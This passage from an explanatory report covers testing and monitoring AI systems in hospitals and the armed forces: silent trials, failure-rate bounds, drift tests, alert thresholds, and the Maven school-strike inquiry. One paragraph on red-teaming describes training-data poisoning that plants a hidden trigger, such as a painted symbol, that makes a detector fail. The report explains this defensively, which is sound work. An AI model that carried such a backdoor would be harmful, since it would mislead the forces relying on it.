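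Analysts may have failed to correct the entry, and planners may also have skipped a check because they believed the software had done it. Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have caught the error is the least certain part. It gained some support later, when Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies, but the account doesn't give the number of anomalies caught or errors missed.

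The accounts also conflict about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which formed part of Maven. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. None of these roles would show that the model chose to attack a school, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike.

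The investigation that could settle these questions remains unpublished. ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the Los Angeles Times reported in September that the United States had yet to do so publicly, although officials described the investigation as nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while lawmakers in both houses of Congress had drafted bills to force its release. The report had still not appeared in late November, according to Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران*, which summarises an article in *The Atlantic*.

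## Testing before the system is used

Once a deployer has written down the operating conditions, it can test whether the system works under them. Testing on old records costs less than testing on live cases, so it makes sense to do it first and return a failing system to the developer before spending more.

### From old records to other hospitals

Held-out cases picked at random cover the same period as the training data. With a *split by time*, the developer instead trains on records up to, say, December 2023 and tests on records from 2024, so the score reflects any changes between the two periods. The time between training and test records should match the intended use. A hospital that plans to retrain its model once a year needs results for records up to twelve months after the training data end. Each test record should also contain only what staff knew when the prediction would have been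 made, or the test will be easier than live use.

Splitting data by time doesn't show how well a model works at other hospitals, so the developer has to test it at a site that supplied no training data. The difference in performance can be large. In RARE25, a 2025 competition, eleven teams built models to find early neoplasia (abnormal growth that can become cancer) in endoscope images of patients with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals and the hidden images from twelve (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*). One team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images and 0.771 on a separate development set.

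That team blamed differences between hospitals and imaging conditions, but the training set also had only 158 positive images. Some of the training images also had compression marks from anonymisation that the test images lacked. Another team suspected that duplicates had inflated its excellent cross-validation score, because the public images it used for pretraining may have overlapped with the competition's images.

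Testing at one outside hospital cannot show how much performance varies among hospitals. If the vendor has data from several, it can leave out each in turn, train the model on the rest and test it on the one left out. The lowest of these scores is more useful to a buyer than the average, since the buyer does not know which of these hospitals its own will resemble.

*Local validation* removes that guesswork. The deployer runs the exact version it intends to use on its own recent records, with its own definition of the outcome. If the vendor has fine-tuned the model on local data, the test records must be more recent than that data. A regulator's approval does not replace this test. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers searched trial registries and publications for the 1,357 AI devices that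 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025, and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three.

### The silent trial

Old records can differ from the live data feed in ways that nobody has noticed. In a *silent trial*, the model runs on live cases, but staff who could act on its output do not see it. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where a model reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts which will need surgery for a blockage.

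The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. On new patients from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected that differences between the two groups of patients were the cause. The new patients were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and the ratio of left to right kidneys was different. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

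The main cause was the file format, which was JPEG for the training images and PNG for the new ones. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. After retraining on both sets of images, the model scored 0.92 in a second silent trial. Testing on more of the old JPEG files would not have revealed the fault.

A silent trial also shows whether the data arrive in time. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring delays, missing inputs and how often the model is run on patients it was not built for. The trial should last long enough to cover some ordinary variation. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* gives month-by-month results from a six-month silent trial at a London children's hospital, in which a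 model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions.

In a silent trial, staff do not see the predictions, so treatment does not change in response to them and the outcomes remain a fair test. This also means the trial cannot show whether nurses will respond to an alarm, ignore it or trust a low score too much. Testing that requires a *limited release*, in which a few wards or one military unit use the output while still following the ordinary procedure. Measured accuracy is harder to interpret during a limited release because, as with warnings of war, people can act on an alarm and prevent the outcome it predicted, and the alarm is then counted as false. To find out whether patients do better, the hospital needs a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random.

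### Choosing the test conditions

Testers can use the statement of operating conditions to decide what to sample. The specimen detector is meant for three types of launcher, two kinds of terrain and two cameras, at heights of 1,000 to 3,000 metres. Testing at the bottom, middle and top of the height range gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. With 300 trials, each combination gets about eight, which is enough to expose a gross failure but not to measure an error rate. A tester can give every combination a few trials and use the rest where a mistake would do most harm or where the data review found a gap, such as partial concealment, which appears in only nine images.

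The exclusions need tests too. If the software is supposed to show "not valid here" over snow, testers should give it pictures of snow. For the sepsis alarm, they can create dummy records of a child, a pregnant patient and an adult with no recent blood pressure reading, then check that the software hides the score.

As with the patients over 80 in the earlier example, an average can hide a failure, so testers should report results separately for each condition. Suppose the detector finds 92% of launchers in clear air and 30% in light haze, and haze makes up 5% of the test. The average is 89%, which would pass a requirement of 85%, even though a unit using the detector on a hazy day would miss 70% of launchers.

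Sensitivity is hardest to assess in small groups. Kwong and colleagues checked their retrained model by sex, affected side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and took a sensitivity above 90% in every group as support for its safety. But the 100% sensitivity for girls was based on six obstructed kidneys. If the model missed 39% of such kidneys, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six. Among patients with swelling on both sides, the 100% sensitivity was based on a single obstructed kidney. A table of subgroup results should therefore give the number of positive cases beside each percentage.

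The tester can collect extra cases from a small group by going further back in the records, then weight the groups by their real proportions when calculating an overall figure. In defence, a unit can stage a rare condition, for example by parking a launcher under a net and flying over it. Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each comparison, there is a 64% chance that at least one group looks significantly worse by accident. A poor result in one group is therefore a reason to collect new cases from that group before deciding anything.

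### Why an enriched test set overstates PPV

Testers often include extra positive cases because a sample with the natural proportion may contain too few to measure sensitivity. The PPV from such a test does not apply to ordinary use. The hidden RARE25 test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia, so 12% were positive. For routine surveillance, the organisers assumed about one positive image for every 100 normal ones. They redrew the test set 1,000 times, each time keeping all the normal images and sampling enough positive ones to match that ratio.

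The winning model had a PPV of 32% on the full set, at the threshold that caught 90% of the positive images. On the redrawn sets, its median PPV was 3.5%. The arithmetic explains nearly all of the fall:

| | Full test set | One positive per 100 normal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive images | 3,232 | 232 |
| Correct alarms at 90% sensitivity | 2,909 | 209 |
| False alarms | about 6,180 | about 6,180 |
| PPV | 32% | 3.3% |

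The model raised a false alarm on about 27% of the normal images in both cases, but a doctor would check almost 30 flagged images for each correct one, up from three. The model's AUROC on the full set was 0.92, and no team reached a positive predictive value of 4% on the redrawn sets.

A buyer can make the same correction using a vendor's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence on its own wards. This works only if the positive cases in the test resemble those in practice. All the RARE25 teams' models caught the advanced growths, but most struggled with very subtle ones. A test set with too many advanced cases would therefore also overstate sensitivity, and changing the ratio of positive to normal images would not fix that.

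### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system completes 300 test trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure in those 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. When there are no failures in n trials, the bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

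The bound covers only the conditions that the testers sampled, in the same proportions. If 270 of the trials took place over desert and 30 over scrub, the bound for scrub alone is 9.5%. The trials give no bound for snow, because none took place over it.

Independence matters just as much, and 300 video frames from ten flights are far from independent. To allow for this, statisticians divide the 300 frames by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per flight and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same flight. The result is the approximate number of independent trials.

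| Correlation within a flight | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A test with no failures cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count flights, so a tester who wants a 1% bound needs 300 flights. Hospitals face the same problem with repeated measurements. The 523 kidney observations in the first Toronto silent trial came from only 150 children, so they carried less information than observations from 523 different children would have.

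### How armed forces test

Armed forces traditionally test in two stages. In *developmental testing*, engineers check that a system meets its technical specifications. In *operational testing*, ordinary users try to carry out a mission with it in conditions as close to combat as possible. The first stage is roughly like a hospital's tests on old records, and the second is roughly like its silent trial and limited release. An aircraft must pass developmental testing before operational testing begins, and goes back to the engineers if it fails.

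A National Academies committee that studied AI testing at the request of the US Air Force concluded that this sequence does not suit AI, because developers have to keep retraining models after fielding them. In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a chapter of its 2023 report, the committee found no clear line between the two stages for AI. As of 2023, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and the Pentagon's central test office, DOT&E, had not yet published formal guidance for the whole department.

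The committee agreed with DOT&E that a substantial update to a system that can lead to lethal effects should pass a new operational test before the update is fielded. The test could be short and, in some cases, be run in simulation. On Project Maven, one developer's test software had cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours.

Bad weather and worn sensors can be part of an ordinary test plan, but testing against an opponent's tricks requires a *red team*, a group that plays the opponent. The summary of the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends that the Air Force set up such teams and test its systems against the threats they uncover. It also warns that defences trained on known attacks do not work against new ones. A useful exercise would give the red team several weeks with the detector itself and a supply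 of nets and dummies, and would report the detection rate for each trick separately.

The 300-trial bound does not apply to such an exercise, because an opponent who finds one trick that works will use it every time. Testing may also miss some attacks entirely. An opponent who tampers with the training data can plant a hidden trigger, such as a painted symbol, that makes the model fail only when the symbol appears. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls testing for every possible trigger intractable and recommends protecting the data and monitoring the system in use.

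American capacity for independent testing has shrunk since that report. A January 2023 Pentagon directive made DOT&E responsible for evaluating whether the autonomous weapons it oversees had been tested rigorously in realistic conditions, including possible adversary action. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he argued an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon also ended all the work the Institute for Defense Analyses, a think tank, was doing for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

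GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's investigative agency, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared that the armed services could use a faster acquisition route to avoid some operational tests. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of that route.

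DOT&E's own *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is more favourable, describing the office as continuing its mission to provide rigorous, independent evaluations. Both accounts could be true if the office still does its job but in less depth. GAO's findings cover weapons in general and rest partly on staff opinion, so they do not establish that any particular AI system went into service with too little testing, but they do make it riskier for a commander to assume that someone else has checked a system.

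### Setting the alert threshold

Version 2 of Epic's model needed very different thresholds at the four sites Wong and colleagues studied, so a hospital should set its own threshold using results from local validation or the silent trial.

Consider an invented silent trial that covers 2,000 patients over 50 days, 100 of whom develop sepsis.

| Threshold | Septic patients caught | False alarms | PPV | Alarms per day |
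|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 475 | 16% | 11.3 |
| 30 | 80 | 190 | 30% | 5.4 |
| 40 | 60 | 76 | 44% | 2.7 |

Lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 would catch ten more septic patients but would also cause 285 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed case is and how much time nurses have. If they can properly assess six patients a day, 30 is the lowest of these thresholds they can keep up with.

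The deployer should choose the threshold on one set of cases and check it on later ones. Kwong and colleagues aimed for 90% sensitivity because missing a blocked kidney was worse than raising a false alarm. In the second silent trial, their threshold gave the retrained model 99% sensitivity but only 52% specificity, so about half of the healthy kidneys triggered a false alarm. The model ranked patients well, so a somewhat higher threshold would probably have removed many of those false alarms.

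### Writing the release and stop criteria

The deployer should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. By the end of a trial, people have spent money and made promises, and it's easy to find a reason to exclude a disappointing month. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first good one also makes a false pass more likely. If each of five checks on accumulating data has a 5% chance of a false pass, the overall chance is about 14%. Military test plans already include thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points, and a hospital can do the same on one page. The figures below are for the invented sepsis alarm.

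| Stage | Proceed if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, until 100 patients have developed sepsis | The alarm catches at least 80 of the 100, and at least 25% of alarms are correct | More than 10% of patients have no score on any two days in a week |
| Limited release on two wards for eight weeks | Nurses assess 90% of flagged patients within 30 minutes | Alarms exceed 12 a day for two days running, or a patient is harmed because staff relied on a low score |
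| Either stage | The version and data feed stay the same throughout | The vendor changes the model without notice |

A model with a true sensitivity of 70% has about a 2% chance of catching 80 or more of the 100 patients, so the rule protects well against a weak model. But a model with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail almost half the time. The plan should therefore say how to handle intermediate results, for example by extending the trial by another 100 septic patients if the model catches 70 to 79. The stop criteria rely mostly on things staff can count the same day, because outcomes may take weeks to confirm. Detecting a gradual decline takes many more cases and should be done through monitoring after release.

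### Can small hospitals and urgent operations afford this?

The main objection to local validation is that it takes money, time and staff. *AI as an intervention* favours prospective tests but acknowledges that they are expensive, especially randomised trials. A hospital with 40 septic patients a year would need two and a half years to collect 100 cases, and may have no statistician. An army under missile attack cannot spend six months on a silent trial.

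The simplest checks catch some of the worst faults. The Toronto model flagged every kidney, which anyone could have seen in the first week, before any outcomes were known. Running the model on last year's records also costs much less than a randomised trial. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to review a chart, 300 charts take 100 hours. In the invented trial above, the threshold of 30 produced 190 false alarms in 50 days, or nearly 1,400 a year. At ten minutes each, nurses would spend about 230 hours a year on them, so a hospital that lacks the staff time for the review should consider whether it has enough to handle the alarms.

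Small hospitals can also pool their cases and have a shared team analyze them. They should still look at each hospital's results separately, since pooling can hide a site where the model fails. Pooling helps least with faults peculiar to one hospital, so the objection still largely applies to those. A hospital with only ten septic patients in its test cannot estimate sensitivity precisely. It can still check its data feed and alarm rate, restrict the model to patients like those in the pooled data, and keep its ordinary sepsis checklist.

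In an urgent operation, delay also harms people, and a detector that finds some launchers may be better than none. This supports using an undertested system to add to what analysts find, with people confirming each detection. It does not support letting the system replace the analysts' search or declare an area safe, because then nobody would notice what it missed. An armed force can also do much of the work before an emergency. It can keep a protected set of test images, agree on its stop criteria in peacetime, and rehearse a short test that a unit can run within hours of receiving an update.

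## Monitoring before outcomes are known

A system that passed every test can still fail later, and the outcomes that would reveal the failure may not be known for weeks or years. In the meantime, the deployer can compare recent inputs and outputs with earlier ones, estimate accuracy from the model's confidence scores, and flag individual cases that are unlike the training data.

### Why outcomes arrive late or never

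Some outcomes take time to happen. Staff can't check a prediction that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days until the 30 days are over. At 40 patients a day, they will have acted on 1,200 predictions before they can check the first. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) compares these delays across several fields. Banks learn about most fraudulent card payments within days, insurers wait months or years to learn how a claim turned out, and some clinical outcomes take years.

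Other outcomes are never recorded, for example when doctors don't test a patient or a treatment prevents the predicted event. A radar operator rarely finds out whether a faint echo was a ship. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that uncooperative targets are hard to verify at the time, and that labelling echoes afterwards requires manual checking or evidence from other sources.

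*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delay affects a monitor that needs outcomes. In its simulation, the positive predictive value of a mental-health model declined over 20 steps, or about 33 days. The alarm came several steps late when outcomes were delayed by a week, and never came when they were delayed by a month. The month-long delay made a missed alarm almost inevitable, because only the outcomes from the first two steps would have arrived before the simulation ended.

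### Three tests for a change in a batch

A deployer can run a *two-sample test* to check whether the data have changed. The test compares a reference sample, from a period when the model worked well, with a window of recent cases. It raises an alarm if chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several such tests in *Failing Loudly*.

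The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* handles one variable at a time, such as temperature or the model's risk score. For each possible value z, the deployer calculates the share of old cases at or below z and the share of new cases at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose that 70% of patients in the silent trial scored below 20, that 58% do so this month, and that the gap between the two percentages is smaller at every other cutoff. D, the largest gap, is then 0.12. With n old and m new cases, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). For 10,000 old cases and 500 new ones, this threshold is about 0.062, so the change would raise an alarm.

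Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how variables go together. If fever and a fast pulse stop occurring in the same patients, the distribution of each may look exactly as before. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It starts from a similarity score for any two cases, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they grow further apart. The deployer then averages this score over pairs of old cases, pairs of new cases and mixed pairs:

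MMD² = (average old–old) + (average new–new) − 2 × (average old–new)

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. It would be close to zero if both samples came from the same distribution. To judge whether 0.12 is large, the deployer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" at random, recalculates MMD², and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The change is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 50 of the 1,000 shuffled values are at least as large as the real one. Larger samples need much more computation, since 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases already make about two million pairs.

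The third method trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The deployer takes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If the data have not changed, its accuracy should be no better than chance, and it would get 113 or more of 200 test cases right less than 5% of the time. This method also picks out the cases that look most typical of the new data, so a person can examine them and perhaps notice that they all come from one scanner.

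Rabanser and colleagues tested these methods on simulated shifts in two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. The table shows how often each method detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

| New cases in the window | Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's outputs | MMD on compressed images | Old-versus-new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
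| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | Not run | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues got the best overall results by applying the simplest test to the probabilities that the model already produces. This suits hospitals whose vendors disclose those probabilities but not how the model works. Prevalence shift, which they simulated by removing some or all examples of one class, was among the hardest changes to detect. The same test detected it in 7% of trials with 200 cases and 70% of trials with 10,000.

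### Choosing the reference period and the window

The best reference data usually comes from the silent trial or local validation, because the deployer measured the model's performance on those cases. The vendor's training data may be unavailable, and it may have differed from local data from the start.

A hospital that compares each month with the previous one can miss slow drift. If the average age of its patients rises by 0.2 years a month, no monthly comparison is likely to raise an alarm, even though the average rises by nearly five years over two years. Comparing each month with a fixed reference period avoids this, but may raise an alarm every winter if that period covers only a summer. Once the hospital has a full year of data, it can compare January with the previous January as well as with the fixed reference period.

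Plotting all the months together helps distinguish seasonal patterns from lasting changes. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that measures the distance between the data distributions of every pair of months, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It draws the months as points on a map, with similar months close together. A seasonal pattern appears as a loop, and a new laboratory method appears as a jump. The software can also compare hospitals the same way.

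A larger window makes smaller shifts detectable but takes longer to fill. With 10,000 reference cases, a gap must reach 19 percentage points to be significant on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test if the window holds 50 cases, but only 2.4 points if it holds 5,000. At 40 patients a day, collecting 5,000 cases takes four months. With 100,000 cases on each side, even a gap of 0.6 points is significant, though it would hardly ever matter. The deployer should therefore set a minimum size of change as well as a significance level. Lenders commonly do this with the population stability index, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* gives 0.2 as their typical limit.

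### The false-alarm problem

If a sepsis model has 50 inputs and a hospital tests each one for shift every week at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a week when nothing has changed. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a given week is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 tests, a 5% level becomes 0.1% per test. But the hospital repeats the tests every week, so it runs 2,600 a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, it would have to divide by 2,600 instead of 50.

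| Level for each test | Chance of a false alarm in a week | Chance in a year | Gap needed with 500 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Almost 100% | 6.2 points |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 93% | 8.9 points |
| 0.0019% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 11.0 points |

Stricter tests miss larger changes, up to 11 points at the strictest level, as the last column shows. In practice the inputs are correlated. For example, patients with a fever tend to have a fast pulse. This correlation usually makes the chance of at least one false alarm lower than in the table, but it also means that one unusual week can set off several tests at once. Running fewer tests is often better than making each one stricter. The results of Rabanser and colleagues support starting with one test on the model's score.

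Repeated measurements cause more false alarms because 96 scores from one patient in a day carry far less information than one score from each of 96 patients. The same is true of video frames from a single flight. The hospital can avoid the extra false alarms by using one score per patient, such as the first or the highest.

No single alarm threshold is right for every set of patients. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical risk models, tested a drift monitor on 48 runs, each with an artificial shift. At its middle threshold setting, the monitor caught 40 of the shifts after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. One of the three random seeds accounted for all the false alarms and another for seven of the eight misses, so the same threshold was too sensitive for one simulated cohort and too lax for another. A deployer should therefore test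 its alarm thresholds on its own past data by counting how often the alarms would have gone off in months when nothing was wrong.

### Detected changes that do no harm

Even a genuine change in the data may not seriously harm a model's performance. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studied general-purpose models for tabular data. On four datasets, including one on readmissions of patients with diabetes, five standard detectors all separated old cases from new ones with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Yet any drop in accuracy was smaller than 4.84 percentage points, the paper's threshold for harm, though a hospital might well object to losing four points.

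In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that finds tumours in tissue images. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner, and the new images came from two hospitals with other scanners. On two common measures of shift, both new sites differed from the reference about 25 times as much as random batches of reference images did. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one new site and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the other. On a third measure, the shift was about 130 times the random-batch baseline at the site where AUROC fell and 270 times at the site where it rose, so ranking the sites by size of shift would have flagged the wrong site as the greater concern.

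*A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 a monitor at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, detected a shift in one of the 48 inputs to a model that predicts hospital admissions. The input was the latest result of a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. In a simulation without a correction, predicted risk after 18 months had changed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. The paper calls such errors clinically meaningful, which seems overstated for most of these patients, and it reports changes in predictions, not in accuracy. Still, the monitor found a fault in the data that nobody would have seen in an individual chart.

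Some methods try to respond only to harmful shifts. One, Detectron, trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on the new cases while agreeing with it on the old ones. Where training data are plentiful, the second model can rarely do both. If it disagrees unusually often, the training data probably do not determine how to classify the new cases. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) tested versions of this method on heart-disease records with as few as 10 new patients. However, Detectron is designed to detect harmful covariate shift and is unreliable if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes another approach, in which a separate model estimates the deployed model's errors. The paper notes that none of the recent methods it covers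 specifies what the deployer should do after an alarm.

Labeling a few cases can show more directly whether a shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish old data from new, having an expert label the cases it most confidently identifies as new, and then checking the model on those. A doctor could review 20 such charts in an afternoon. Because these cases are the most unusual, the model's error rate may well be higher on them than on patients in general, but if it gets nearly all of them right, the shift is probably harmless.

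### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually attaches a probability to each answer, and a deployer can use these probabilities to estimate accuracy without any labels. The simplest estimate is *average confidence*. If a detector's average confidence over 1,000 images is 0.90, the estimated accuracy is 90%. Averaging the predicted risks of the alarms alone estimates PPV, since ten alarms with predicted risks of 50% should include about five correct ones.

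This works only if the model is calibrated on the new data. In the earlier example, where sepsis became five times rarer, patients with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 16%. The estimate would still count each of them as half a correct alarm. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces a tool for medical images that calibrates confidence separately for each class, which makes it less sensitive to changes in prevalence.

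*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which estimates a model's error rate on new, unlabelled cases without assuming that its probabilities are accurate. The deployer first measures the error rate on labelled validation cases from the old distribution. If the model got 10% of them wrong, the deployer finds the confidence level that 10% of them fall below, say 0.72. If 23% of new cases fall below 0.72, the estimated error rate on those new cases is 23%.

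In the experiments, ATC estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did. After recalibration on the old data, average confidence misjudged accuracy on satellite images by 12.8 percentage points on average, and ATC by 2.7. Both methods did worse when a familiar category contained unfamiliar kinds of object, as would happen if a launcher detector were used on images of a new type of launcher. On one set of animal images, the errors were 26.1 points for average confidence and 11.4 for ATC. On one set of man-made objects, they were 29.9 and 18.3.

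ATC assumes that a given level of confidence separates right from wrong answers as well on new data as on old. Garg and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because unlabelled data cannot determine accuracy without restrictions on the model or the kind of shift. They also prove that no single method works for both covariate shift and prevalence shift. The invented sepsis alarm from the first section shows why. On wards where 10% of patients have sepsis, it flags 170 of every 1,000 patients, 110 of them wrongly. Suppose that it now flags 240.

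| Explanation for the rise | Patients with sepsis | Share of alarms that are correct | Patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: a flag means the same as before | 131 | 47% | 145 |
| Prevalence shift: sepsis is more common | 200 | 67% | 120 |

The number of flags is the same in both rows, and the hospital cannot tell from it which explanation is right.

Zang and colleagues show that estimating a detector's error rate from its confidence can be badly misleading. They used 71 radar recordings of the sea off Yantai in China, made over three days in November 2022 in conditions from calm to rough. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each on the other 70. When the task was to decide whether a target was present, the average-confidence estimate of the error rate was off by 32.2 percentage points and the ATC estimate by 27.1. These figures weight each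 band of true error rates equally, which emphasises the recordings on which the detectors did badly, so the estimates for an ordinary recording were probably better. But both methods greatly overestimated the detectors' accuracy on the bad recordings, which are the ones a monitor needs to catch.

Average confidence measures how far the detector's probabilities lie from its own answers. If rough seas make it label waves as ships with 95% confidence, the estimated error is only 5%, even though those labels are wrong. The detector assigns each echo the label with the highest probability, so no other set of labels could lie closer to its probabilities. The accuracy estimate can also be too low. A detector that is always right but only 60% confident would get an estimate of 60%. On unfamiliar data, however, neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes the estimate too high.

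Zang and colleagues replace the detector's own answers with the class proportions in the training data. If a fifth of the training echoes contained targets and the detector now finds them in half of the echoes, the mismatch raises the estimated error. Their best version's estimate was off by only 2.2 points. But the method assumes that the proportion of targets has not changed, which seems to have been roughly true of these recordings. If the sea were empty and the detector correctly reported no targets, the method would estimate an error rate of about 20%. It would also misjudge the detector when an opponent gathers ships for an attack, because the proportion of targets would have risen.

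Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the pathology experiment. Guan and Zhou measured how far, on average, the model's tumour probabilities lay from 50%, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the site where the model failed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the site where it did well. The experiment used 20 batches of images from each site but only two sites, so the agreement between confidence and accuracy could be luck. Together with the radar results, the experiment suggests that a fall in confidence is a good reason to investigate, but that steady confidence is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

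### Flags on single unusual cases

Batch tests and accuracy estimates describe groups, so they don't identify an individual patient whose data are unlike anything in the training set. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that withholds its prediction for such patients. COMPOSER converts the patient's data into a compact numerical summary and compares it with two stored sets, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. The comparison uses *conformal prediction*, a method that measures how unusual a new case is relative to stored examples. If the case does not match closely enough, COMPOSER labels it "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

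COMPOSER was evaluated on past records from intensive care units and emergency departments in two American health systems. The table gives the range across three groups of patients in each setting. A window is one occasion when the model would normally produce a score.

| Setting | Windows withheld, patients without sepsis | Windows withheld, patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
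| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER withheld about half as many predictions for septic windows as for non-septic ones. In the median group, it withheld predictions for every septic window in just 1.1% of septic patients.

It is less clear how much the withholding improved the alarms. In intensive care at the outside hospital, COMPOSER produced 85.5% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network, but its PPV was 24.3%, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary network. Such a large drop in false alarms should have raised PPV much more, unless correct alarms also fell or the two figures count alarms differently. COMPOSER also handled missing data differently from the ordinary network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding.

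Staff also need to know what to do when there is no score. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not obvious, and suggest separating cases with too much missing data, for which a nurse could order tests, from other unusual cases. The screen should at least make "indeterminate" look different from "low risk". Shashikumar and colleagues also propose using the weekly or monthly share of withheld predictions to trigger a review of the model. This form of batch monitoring takes little extra work because the software already counts withheld predictions.

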